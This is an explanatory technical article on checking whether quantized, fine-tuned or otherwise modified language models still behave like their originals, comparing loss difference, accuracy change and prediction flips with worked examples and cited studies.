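# Checking that a modified model still matches its original: loss difference, accuracy change and prediction mismatch

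## Comparing a modified model with its original

A large language model consists of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to compute a response to an input. After a developer trains, tests and releases a model, people often use a modified copy of it. Someone may have rounded the weights so that they fit on a cheaper chip, trained the model further on a company's documents, or loaded it into faster software. Behavioural fidelity is how closely the modified model's outputs match those of the original model, the one before the change, on the same inputs, whether or not the outputs are correct.

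People who claim that a modified model matches its original usually support the claim with one or more of three measurements, taken by running both models on the same test data: the change in average loss, the change in accuracy, and the share of inputs on which the two models give different answers. Interpreting these measurements requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

### From input to answer

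A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the context "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". To generate text, the software picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. It can pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

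Classification also uses next-token probabilities. To label a review, an evaluator gives the model the review and an unfinished sentence about its sentiment, then checks whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. In a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator takes the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer. If the options are whole phrases, the scoring program combines the probabilities of each phrase's tokens, usually with a correction for length.

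Accuracy is the share of questions on which the top choice is the correct one. It ignores how close the runner-up came. Loss uses the probability itself:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th correct token or label, and N is the number of them. The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A token's loss is 0.105 nats if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, 0.693 at 0.5 and 2.303 at 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L.

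A small change to a model's weights shifts nearly all of its output probabilities a little. The answer changes only where the shift reverses the order of the two most probable options, which is most likely where their probabilities were already close. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls the gap between them the top margin. In longer text, one changed token can have a larger effect because it becomes part of the context for every later token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) therefore separates three effects that a benchmark score combines: how far a modification moves the probabilities, how many token choices change as a result, and how those changed tokens lead to a different final answer.

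### What people change

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate values (activations), with fewer bits. If a block of weights lies between −0.8 and 1.2, four bits allow 16 evenly spaced values, 0.133 apart, so rounding moves a weight by up to 0.067. Eight bits allow 256 values, which reduces the largest move to about 0.004. Quantization makes the file smaller and lets the model answer faster. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) reports measured speedups of 1.7 to 3.7 times over the 16-bit format.

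Pruning deletes weights or entire layers that seem to contribute little. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, often by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. Merging combines an adapter with the main weights, or combines the weights of several fine-tuned models. Editing changes a few weight matrices so that the model gives a new answer about a single fact, such as who runs a company.

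A model's behaviour can also change when its weights stay the same. Inference engines, the programs that run a model for users, translate its operations into routines for particular hardware, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that the choices made in this translation can alter numerical results. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), drawing on a deployment, notes that an engine can load a released model exactly and still compute its outputs differently from the library that trained it. These differences arise because computers round after each addition, so (a+b)+c need not equal a+(b+c). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can respond differently depending on the hardware, the software and the batch of requests it is processing.

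People who quantize a model or move it to a new engine hope its behavior stays the same, while those who fine-tune or edit it want to change only a specific part of that behavior.

### Why the copy has to match

Benchmark results and safety tests describe the model they were run on. Users of a modified copy generally rely on the original's results anyway, because there are a great many copies and retesting each one would be expensive. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights.

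European rules explicitly allow some of this reliance. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, lets a developer classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as a safe reference. The model's scores on light-weight capability benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Most fine-tuning uses less than that,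 and quantization uses far less.

There is good evidence that this reliance can be mistaken. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose score for text similarity rose by 8 points. However, the largest models tested had only about 7 billion parameters, and none of the 5-, 6- or 8-bit copies showed this pattern, so the problem may mainly affect small models that are heavily compressed. *UniComp* (2026), which also covers pruning, similarly concludes that retained performance is not a good proxy for reliability.

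*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that conclusions about a fine-tuned model's safety can change with the choice of safety benchmark and automated judge. They also found that these judges are unreliable when the model responds with incoherent text.

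### The paired design

In a paired comparison, both models receive the same inputs under the same settings, and the evaluator compares their outputs input by input. Kübler and colleagues liken this to testing the same patients before and after a treatment. If the models received different inputs, their scores could differ because one set was harder.

When N questions are scored right or wrong, they fall into four groups: both models get *a* questions wrong, only the original gets *b* right, only the modified model gets *c* right, and both get *d* right. The original's accuracy is (b+d)/N and the modified model's is (c+d)/N, so the accuracy change is (c−b)/N, which leaves out the questions where both models have the same result. An evaluator can't calculate *b* and *c* from the two accuracies alone, and so should keep the individual results as well as the totals.

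The original and the modified model should be tested with the same settings, including the wording of the prompt, any worked examples and their order, the position at which the scoring program reads the answer, and the decoding method. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one model's scores varied by 56 percentage points across prompt and scoring configurations, because one prompt template did not fit the position at which the program looked for the answer. Three compatible configurations agreed to within 2 points. On a Mistral model, the whole spread was 1.6 points, so a set-up that is harmless for one model family can badly distort the measurement for another. If an evaluator tests the original under one template and the copy under another, the difference in scores may come from the templates rather than the modification.

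When two models generate text freely, they no longer share a context once they choose different tokens, so later differences partly reflect the first one. Felicio avoids this with teacher forcing. Both models process the same fixed text, either the original's greedy output or a passage of natural writing, and at each position the evaluator compares their predictions for the next token given the same preceding words. This comparison doesn't measure how an early difference would have grown during free generation.

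### "Is it as good?" and "is it the same?"

If a model and its compressed copy both score 70% on an exam, they may still have answered different questions correctly. The matching scores are enough for someone who chose the model for its exam score, but they are much weaker evidence that observations from months of testing the original also hold for the copy.

Dutta and colleagues sort measures into two types. Capability metrics, such as accuracy, perplexity and loss, score each model against an answer key or a reference text. Distance metrics score the modified model against the original. The two they propose are flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and KL divergence, which compares the models' full probability distributions. They argue that compression is supposed to produce a drop-in replacement, not a more capable model, so its users should want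 to know the distance. They allow that accuracy alone might be enough when the user's task closely resembles the benchmark.

Developers usually check mostly for capability. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) describes a typical release check for a compressed model, which requires perplexity within about 1.15 times the original's, accuracy within a confidence interval, and some comparison of internal signals that needs no labelled data. Some copies that passed this check invented steps when the researchers had them carry out written procedures as agents. The benchmark condition in the European code also tests capability, and a copy that scores lower than the reference passes it, however differently it behaves. The code's other conditions cover only the differences that the developer knows of or could reasonably foresee.

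Keeping a model's predictions the same is harder than keeping its accuracy the same. Helcig and colleagues could preserve benchmark accuracy, within the variation from random sampling, with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, but they needed 5 to 6 bits to keep the next-token probabilities practically indistinguishable from the original's. Not every user needs that close a match. Felicio names some who do, including operators who store a model's outputs for reuse and teams that run regression tests across versions. Applying the original's safety results to the modified model would seem to need it too, but the standard can be too strict, since a fine-tuned copy that corrects the original's mistakes is better even though it matches the original less closely.

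The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that disagreement between two models' predictions can be measured without the correct labels that a performance difference requires. An operator can therefore measure disagreement on ordinary user requests that have no reference answers.

### Ten questions, three numbers

The measures can give different results. Suppose both models answer the same ten multiple-choice questions, and each answer is a single letter and so a single token.

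| Question | Correct answer | Original's answer | Modified model's answer | Original's probability for the correct answer | Modified model's probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | D | D | D | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 3 | A | A | A | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 4 | C | C | C | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 5 | A | A | A | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 6 | D | D | B | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 7 | B | C | B | 0.36 | 0.41 |
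| 8 | C | A | D | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 9 | B | D | D | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 10 | A | A | A | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| All ten | | 7 right | 7 right | loss 0.681 | loss 0.689 |

- Loss difference (modified minus original): 0.689 − 0.681 = +0.008 nats
- Accuracy change (modified minus original): 70% − 70% = 0 percentage points
- Prediction mismatch (share of questions with different answers): 3 of 10, or 30%

The loss difference corresponds to a perplexity about 1.008 times the original's, well below the 1.15 limit. Accuracy is unchanged because only the original gets question 6 right and only the modified model gets question 7 right, so *b* and *c* are both 1 and cancel. Both models get question 8 wrong, so it counts towards *a* and does not affect the accuracy change, even though the modified model answers D where the original answered A.

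Questions 4 and 6 show how the top margin affects whether a prediction changes. In both, the probability of the correct answer fell by 0.04. On question 4, the original gave C a probability of 0.70, and no other letter was close enough for the drop to change the prediction. On question 6, D led with 0.42, so if B had 0.40, the same drop was enough to put B ahead.

*Chinese Decision* (2026) found the same pattern in real models. It compared 8-bit copies of three small models with their 16-bit sources on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 percentage points, but about 1% of the top answers changed.

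## Loss difference

The +0.008 nats in the ten-question example is a loss difference, the modified model's loss minus the original's on the same data. For running text, let pᵢ be the probability that the original gives to the i-th token, given everything before it, and qᵢ the probability that the modified model gives to the same token. Over N tokens,

loss difference = (1/N) · Σ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

A token adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, to the sum if the modified model gives it half the probability the original did, and subtracts the same amount if the modified model gives it twice the probability. A positive result means the modified model predicts this particular text worse.

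Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the ratio of the two perplexities is e raised to the loss difference:

perplexity of modified model / perplexity of original = e^(loss difference)

A loss increase of 0.01 nats means a perplexity about 1% higher. Many people subtract the perplexities instead, but that difference also depends on how hard the text is to predict. An increase of 0.01 nats adds about 0.05 to a perplexity of 5 and 0.2 to a perplexity of 20.

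The figures below come from *Perplexity*, the manual for a measuring tool in llama.cpp, a program that runs quantized models. They compare quantized copies of Llama 3 8B with the 16-bit original on the WikiText-2 test set, a collection of Wikipedia articles that llama.cpp's contributors conventionally use. The loss difference is the logarithm of the perplexity ratio.

| Format | Perplexity ratio | Loss difference (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Positions with the same top token |
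|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 1.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| 6-bit (q6_K) | 1.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 1.0282 | 0.0278 | 0.0313 | 91.9% |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 1.5648 | 0.4478 | 0.4451 | 71.1% |

### What it registers

Measuring loss requires no separate answer key, because the correct token at each position is the one that comes next in the text. An evaluator can therefore use any document, including text from a specialised field for which nobody has written exam questions. Each token provides a measurement, whereas a multiple-choice exam gives only one right-or-wrong result per question, however long the question is.

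The loss also responds to changes too small to alter an answer. The drop from 0.70 to 0.66 on question 4 of the ten-question example did not affect accuracy but added 0.059 nats to the sum.

Pairing makes the measure very sensitive. llama.cpp's developers compared two versions of Llama 3 8B that differ only in the 16-bit number format used for the weights. Each version's perplexity was uncertain by about 0.6%, mostly because some passages are harder to predict than others. The same passages were hard for both versions, so most of that uncertainty cancelled in the comparison. The loss difference was 0.0004 nats, with an uncertainty of 0.00009. This measurement was about 70 times more precise than either perplexity alone, enough to detect a change that left the top token the same at 99.7% of positions.

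### How changes cancel

The precision applies only to the average loss difference, which can be zero even when the loss changes on every token. For example, in a two-token text, the original model might give the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, while the modified model gives them 0.25 and 0.4.

- Original: −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.2)/2 = 1.151 nats
- Modified model: −(ln 0.25 + ln 0.4)/2 = 1.151 nats

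The loss difference is exactly zero, and both models have a perplexity of 3.16, even though one probability halved and the other doubled. The loss depends only on the product of the probabilities, which is 0.1 for both models.

Something close to this happens in real quantized models. Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-probability for each token of WikiText-2 under four ways of quantizing Llama 2 13B. The changes were spread roughly symmetrically around zero, like random noise added to the original's log-probabilities. Gains on some tokens offset most of the losses on others. The original's perplexity was 4.57, and the quantized models' ranged from 4.57 to 4.72, a rise of at most 3.3%.

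They also added artificial noise to the log-probabilities of the chat version of the model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, while the share of the text's tokens that the model would have chosen under greedy decoding fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. I would not read too much into the perfectly constant perplexity, since it requires probabilities that no longer sum to one.

A real model's last step rescales its outputs to sum to one, and after that step this kind of noise raises the loss. Dutta and colleagues offer Gaussian noise only as a reasonable proxy for compression.

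Gains and losses are also nearly symmetric in the table's 6-bit copy. The probability of the correct token fell by 0.007 percentage points on average, with 1% of tokens losing at least 6.8 points and another 1% gaining at least 6.4. llama.cpp's developers take such symmetry as a sign that quantization is "essentially just adding noise", and a longer tail of losses as a sign of real damage. In the 2-bit copy, 1% of tokens lost at least 87 points, while another 1% gained at least 26.

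### Why the source of the text matters

Whether the changes cancel depends on who wrote the text. Suppose that in some context the source, a person or a program, writes token x next with probability h(x), while the original predicts p(x) and the modified model q(x). The expected losses are:

- Original: −Σ h(x) ln p(x)
- Modified model: −Σ h(x) ln q(x)

KL divergence, which has uses of its own as a measure of fidelity, is KL(a, b) = Σ a(x) ln(a(x)/b(x)). Each expected loss equals the source's own unpredictability, −Σ h(x) ln h(x), plus the KL divergence from the source to the model. The unpredictability is the same for both models, so subtracting removes it:

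expected loss difference = KL(h, q) − KL(h, p)

The loss difference compares how far the original and modified models are from the source. It is zero when they are equally far from it, even if they are far from each other, and negative when the modified model is closer.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the next token is always A or B, with equal probability. The original model assigns 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, and the modified model reverses these probabilities. Both have an expected loss of 0.916 nats, so the expected loss difference is zero, but under greedy decoding the original always picks A and the modified model always picks B.

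Now let the original write the text, so that h = p. The term KL(h, p) vanishes and

expected loss difference = KL(p, q)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*). In the A-or-B case it is 0.832 nats, corresponding to a perplexity 2.3 times the original's. The models are the same as before, and only the text has changed.

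The general formula can also be written with the KL divergence between the models as its leading term:

expected loss difference = KL(p, q) + Σ (h(x) − p(x)) · ln(p(x)/q(x))

The sum on the right is negative if the modification raised the probability of tokens that the source uses more often than the original predicted. There is no particular reason to expect rounding errors to do this, so for ordinary quantization the sum should be small and the loss difference close to the KL divergence. The table fits this fairly well at 4 bits (0.028 against 0.031) and 2 bits (0.448 against 0.445), and less well at 8 bits, where both numbers are tiny.

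Further training is different because it is meant to move the model towards a source. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of repairing a 4-bit copy of a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. One continued training on reference text, and the other trained the copy to reproduce the original's output probabilities. They tested both repaired copies on about 8 million tokens of held-out text from the same dataset.

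| Model | Loss | KL divergence from the original | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.408 | 0 | 46.0% | 66.5% |
| Trained on reference text | 0.408 | 0.311 | 41.5% | 63.3% |
| Trained to match the original | 0.416 | 0.004 | 45.6% | 64.5% |

Someone choosing by loss difference would have picked the copy trained on reference text, which matched the original's loss to three decimal places. But compared with the other copy, its predictions were much further from the original's and it scored lower on both benchmarks. Its loss matched because, in the formula, its better fit to the dataset cancelled out a KL divergence of 0.311.

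The difference can also be negative without any training. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to 7 bits, and perplexity on WikiText-2 fell by 5.6%, a loss difference of −0.058 nats. Duan also tracked internal features, the activation patterns that interpretability researchers use to describe what a model is computing, and found that 18.7% of the active ones no longer closely followed their original pattern. At 6 bits, the sign of the loss difference depended on how Duan measured perplexity. Perplexity rose by 4% when Duan cut the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens, but fell when each prediction could draw on a longer sliding window.

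A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct predictions either. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a new model that is more confident than the old one has a better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose that, on questions with two options, the original gives its chosen option a probability of 0.7 and is right 8 times in 10, for a loss of 0.526 nats. A modified model that gives its choice 0.999 and is right 9 times in 10 has a higher loss, 0.692 nats, because it gives the correct option a probability of only 0.001 on the question it gets wrong.

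### Choosing the text

To check whether a copy is as good as the original for some job, an evaluator should use held-out text from that job. WikiText-2 is a convenient default, but few people use a chat model to continue Wikipedia articles, and Qwen's documentation says it is not a good test set for models trained to follow instructions. llama.cpp's developers say that fine-tuning typically raises perplexity even as people rate the outputs more highly. A positive loss difference on WikiText-2 is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is worse.

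Text sampled from the original is the better choice for checking whether the copy is the same, because gains and losses then can't cancel in expectation. The evaluator collects realistic prompts, has the original answer them, and scores both models on those fixed answers. The original must draw each token from its full distribution, without the usual adjustments. For example, Helcig and colleagues give the recommended settings for Qwen3 as a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and a restriction to the 20 most probable tokens. Text sampled with such settings doesn't come from p, so gains and losses could again cancel in expectation.

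The loss difference also fails to measure change on the original model's greedy output. If the original gives its top token probability 0.6 and the modified model gives that token 0.9, the position contributes −0.405 nats, even though the prediction has changed a good deal. If the modified model writes the text, the expected difference is −KL(q, p), so any change makes the modified model look better.

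Detecting a small change from the loss difference on sampled text takes many tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that if two distributions differ by a relative amount δ, the KL divergence between them is typically of order δ². If probabilities typically differ by 5%, the expected loss difference is about 0.05²/2 = 0.00125 nats, while the difference on individual tokens varies by about 0.05 nats in either direction. The expected difference is equal to the standard error with around 1,600 independent tokens, and ten times as large with around 160,000. Computing the KL divergence from both models' full probabilities at each position avoids much of this noise.

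The test text should also be separate from any text used to guide the modification. Some quantization methods use sample text to decide which weights to round most carefully. In llama.cpp's results for Llama 3 8B, using WikiText as the sample lowered the 2-bit copy's perplexity from 9.75 to about 8.65 on a test set from the same collection. Some of that gain may not carry over to other kinds of text. Because the loss is an average per token, both models must split the text into the same tokens. Both scores should also come from the same software.

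### Ranking copies and testing replacement parts

Loss difference remains popular because it takes little compute to measure. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) note in *Displacement Is Not Direction* that volunteers published hundreds of quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, far more than anyone would want to run through a full set of benchmarks. They tested 28 of these and 41 versions of Devstral Small 2, a coding model, to see whether low-compute measures predict benchmark scores.

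Across all the versions, a larger loss difference went with a lower average score. The rank correlation was −0.68 for Qwen and −0.87 for Devstral, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Among the versions closest to the original, it was +0.09 and −0.25, neither distinguishable from zero. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers drew the boundary of the near-original group where the correlation between KL divergence and score stopped being significant. Still, the group contained 17 of the 28 Qwen versions and 16 of the 41 Devstral versions, and users would most likely be choosing among these. Loss difference can identify badly damaged versions, but it is a poor way to pick the best of those close to the original.

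Interpretability researchers use the same measure to test their explanations of a model. They replace the activations at one layer with a simplified reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and see how much the loss rises. Delisle and Tan (2026) call this rise the splice cost in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Interventions that appear similar in size can have very different effects on loss. When Delisle and Tan removed a random direction from the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, the loss rose from 2.578 to 2.585 nats, but removing the direction with the most variation raised it to 8.443.

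Researchers often rescale the splice cost. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

Here L_zero is the loss after replacing the layer's activations with zeros. This baseline can be so bad that a poor reconstruction looks good. If the original's loss is 2.6 nats, zeroing the layer raises it to 10.6, and the reconstruction gives 3.0, then the reconstruction recovers 95% of the loss. But its loss is still 0.4 nats above the original's, which raises perplexity by 49%. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) instead scores its replacement components by KL divergence from the original's predictions, which rules out cancellation.

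### Rare changes

Even without cancellation, a large change in the loss on a few tokens barely changes the average loss. Suppose a modification adds 5 nats to the loss on one token in 10,000 and leaves the others alone. This divides the affected token's probability by 148, which would take it from 0.9 to 0.006. The loss difference is only 5/10,000 = 0.0005 nats, and perplexity rises by 0.05%.

A loss difference of 0.0005 nats is about as much as Llama 3 8B changed when llama.cpp's developers quantized it to 8 bits, or merely converted it between 16-bit formats. A longer test text would measure the difference more precisely, but it would still resemble harmless rounding because the share of affected tokens would stay the same. With one token in 10,000 affected, that token's loss would have to rise by 100 nats to produce an average loss difference of 0.01 nats.

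An evaluator should keep the individual differences and look at the extremes, because the average can hide them. In llama.cpp's measurements, the largest fall in any correct token's probability was 4.7 percentage points for the switch between 16-bit formats and 24.3 points for the 8-bit copy. A fall from 0.9 to 0.006 is 89 points and would stand out in either set of differences, but only if the test text contains the affected token in a context where the change occurs.

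## Accuracy change

The accuracy change is calculated from the four groups of questions in a paired comparison. This table shows the groups for an invented test of 1,000 questions.

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | d = 740 | b = 60 | 800 |
| Original wrong | c = 60 | a = 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The modified model lost *b* questions that the original got right and gained *c* that the original got wrong.

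accuracy change = (c − b)/N = (60 − 60)/1,000 = 0

Suppose also that the modified model gave a different wrong answer from the original's on 30 of the 140 questions in cell *a*. It then answered 150 of the 1,000 questions differently, including 120 flips, but both models scored 80%.

The two accuracies only loosely limit how many questions fall in each cell. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if both models have accuracy A, the share of questions both get right can range from 2A − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to A. If both score 80% on 1,000 questions, the modified model could have missed up to 200 that the original got right, and correctly answered the same number that the original missed. At 95% the limit is 50, so equal scores are more reassuring when the original makes few mistakes.

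Some authors report the change as a percentage of the original's score, which can differ greatly from the change in percentage points. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.8% on a set of medical entrance questions and its 4-bit copy scored 15.8%. That is a fall of 2 percentage points, or 11% of the original's score. Developers of compressed models often report the copy's score as a percentage of the original's and call it recovery. If the original scored 80%, a copy with 99% recovery has lost 0.8 percentage points.

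### What is left after cancellation

A fall of 0.9 points on the 1,000-question test could come from 9 questions changing from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. It could also come from 65 changing from right to wrong and 56 from wrong to right. The accuracy change is the same in both cases, although the modified model has changed far more in the second.

This matters most when the two models are about equally good. A badly damaged copy loses many more questions than it gains, so its accuracy falls. Mild compression tends to produce similar numbers of gains and losses, because wrong answers change more readily than right ones. The difference between the two counts is then mostly due to chance. If each of the 120 flips in the example had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the counts would have differed by about 9 on average, or 0.9 points.

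In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured how much newly correct and newly wrong answers cancel out in practice. He or she collected 1,707 paired results from public records that include the outcome on each question. Each result compares a quantized model with its original on one task, and the models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters.

| Source | Paired results | Median share of questions that flipped | Median accuracy change, ignoring direction |
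|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' copies of 2023-era models | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 points |
| One vendor's copies of Llama 3.1 | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 points |
| All | 1,707 | 12.0% | 2.2 points |

The median flip rate is 5.4 times the median accuracy change. The vendor's copies flipped about a third as many questions as the volunteers' copies, and their accuracy changes were also about a third as large, so the ratio is about 5.2 in both groups. Within a typical single result, the ratio is lower, around 4.

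These ratios also depend on test length. If 12% of questions flip and each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the flips outnumber the net change by about 4 to 1 on a 100-question test and about 14 to 1 on a 1,000-question test. Many of Singh's results come from short tests, such as a single MMLU subject, so "about five times" describes these records and would not hold for every comparison.

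In 145 of the 1,707 results, the quantized model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two models differed in which questions they got right. The median flip rate across the 145 was 7.2%. The most extreme case was a 4-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, which got 34 of 198 questions wrong that the original had got right, and another 34 right that the original had got wrong. Exact ties are more likely on a test that short, and Singh presents the case to illustrate the mechanism, not as a typical result. The records aren't a random sample of quantized models. They include volunteers' copies only where someone had submitted both versions to a public leaderboard, and the vendor tested its own releases.

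Averaging over several benchmarks lets changes cancel a second time, because gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, tested an 8-bit copy of a 35-billion-parameter model in languages other than English. The copy scored 5.5% lower than the original on mathematics, but its average score was 0.2% higher because of small gains in translation and a 3.7% gain on a test of replying in the requested language.

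### Two compressed copies of the same model

People compressing a model often have to choose between methods, which means comparing two modified models. GPTQ and AWQ are two common ways of quantizing weights to 4 bits. Singh applied both to Qwen2.5 7B, tested the quantized models on the same 1,000 school mathematics problems, and averaged the results over five runs with different samples of calibration text, which guides the rounding.

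The GPTQ copy scored 74.3% and the AWQ copy 73.7%, a difference of 0.58 points. On 9.1% of the problems only the GPTQ copy was right, and on 8.5% only the AWQ copy was. Their final answers differed on 28.7% of the problems, so they presumably gave different wrong answers on roughly another 11%.

This was the most extreme of eight comparisons, which covered four models and two benchmarks. The ratio of flips to net difference was 30 to 1 here, and the median across the eight was 12.7 to 1. Singh attributes these high ratios to two 4-bit copies scoring closer to each other than either does to the original, so that more of the changes cancel. The longer tests and the averaging over five runs probably also contributed.

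GPTQ's 0.58-point lead over AWQ is too small to show reliably which method is more accurate. In five of the eight comparisons, including this one, using a different random sample of calibration text reversed which method scored higher.

### The case for accuracy

Accuracy change is still the right measure when all errors are equally serious and the test data resembles what the model will handle in use. Suppose a company uses a model to send 1,000 support emails a day to the right department, and staff forward the misdirected ones. With the models in the example, staff forward 200 emails a day both before and after the modification. The modified model sends 150 emails a day to a different department than the original would have, but the staff have the same amount of work.

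The number of flips can't replace accuracy change because it doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. If one copy loses 100 correct answers and gains 20, and another loses 20 and gains 100, both have 120 flips. On the 1,000-question test, where the original scores 80%, the first copy would score 72% and the second 88%.

Nikolić and colleagues make the same point by splitting the accuracy change into two factors:

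accuracy change = [(b + c)/N] × [(c − b)/(b + c)]

The first factor is the share of questions that flipped, and the second is the balance between gains and losses. Among the 17 versions of Qwen3.6 closest to the original, those with a larger KL divergence had more flips (a rank correlation of 0.94). But neither KL divergence nor the loss difference predicted the average benchmark score, so a user who wants the most capable of these versions still has to test them on tasks.

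Compressed models also appear to keep most of their accuracy on tests closer to real work than multiple-choice exams. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) found that 8-bit copies of Llama 3.1 models kept 99.9% of the originals' score on programming problems and 4-bit copies kept 98.9%. On tests with long documents, every format kept at least 98%. These results are good evidence for someone who needs working programs and doesn't mind which ones fail.

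Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough for a task much like the benchmark. They also describe flips as only a warning, since a difference in behaviour may never make the model perform worse in use. The argument for accuracy is sound under these conditions, but they are harder to meet than they seem.

### When the test doesn't resemble the work

A test on the right subject can still miss a drop in quality if its answer format differs from the model's intended use. Twagirayezu and Mitra tested a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical licensing exam, and it answered 53.1% correctly, against 53.3% for the original. On HealthBench, where a model writes free-text replies in medical conversations, its score was 0.380, against 0.494 for the original, a fall of 23%. The size of that fall is uncertain because the sample had only 150 conversations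 and each model graded its own replies. The 4-bit copy of another model appeared to improve by 9%, which the researchers attribute to this self-grading.

Accuracy on medical questions was also a poor predictor of safety. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B kept its accuracy best on the multiple-choice tests, losing at most 1.7% of the original's score, but it refused 17.8% fewer harmful medical requests than the original.

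Marchisio and colleagues found a similar gap between automatic tests and human judgement. On automatic tests, a 4-bit copy of a 103-billion-parameter model scored 1.7% lower than the original in Japanese and 0.3% lower in French. Native-level speakers who compared the two models' responses to realistic prompts reported falls of 16.0% and 16.6%. The percentages are on different scales, because the raters chose between two responses and were encouraged to avoid ties, but the raters still reported a decline in French where the automatic tests showed almost none.

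Dutta and colleagues also tested free-form answers, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, with GPT-4 as the grader. An 8-bit and a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B matched the original's MMLU accuracy to within 1% but scored 7.06 and 7.02 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while the original scored 7.43. A drop of 0.4 is not decisive on its own, since one 8-bit copy of the 13B model scored 0.35 higher than its original, and the researchers attributed such gains to noise in the grading. But all six compressed copies of the 70B model scored lower than the original. The researchers also read the responses themselves and found lapses, such as a story that didn't begin with the sentence the prompt had specified.

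For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using software tools, a stable score can hide new errors, because a benchmark may tolerate mistakes that a real system would not. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compares 16-bit agents with their 4-bit copies on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. No change in score was statistically significant, and the largest fall was 2 points, but some of the copies made more failed tool calls. The score stayed flat because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per episode and the agents usually recovered from their errors. It would therefore miss the harm if a failed call in deployment charged a customer twice or locked an account. The increase depended on how often the original already made such errors. Qwen 3.6, which rarely called tools that don't exist, showed no increase, while Gemma 4, which was already prone to this, got worse.

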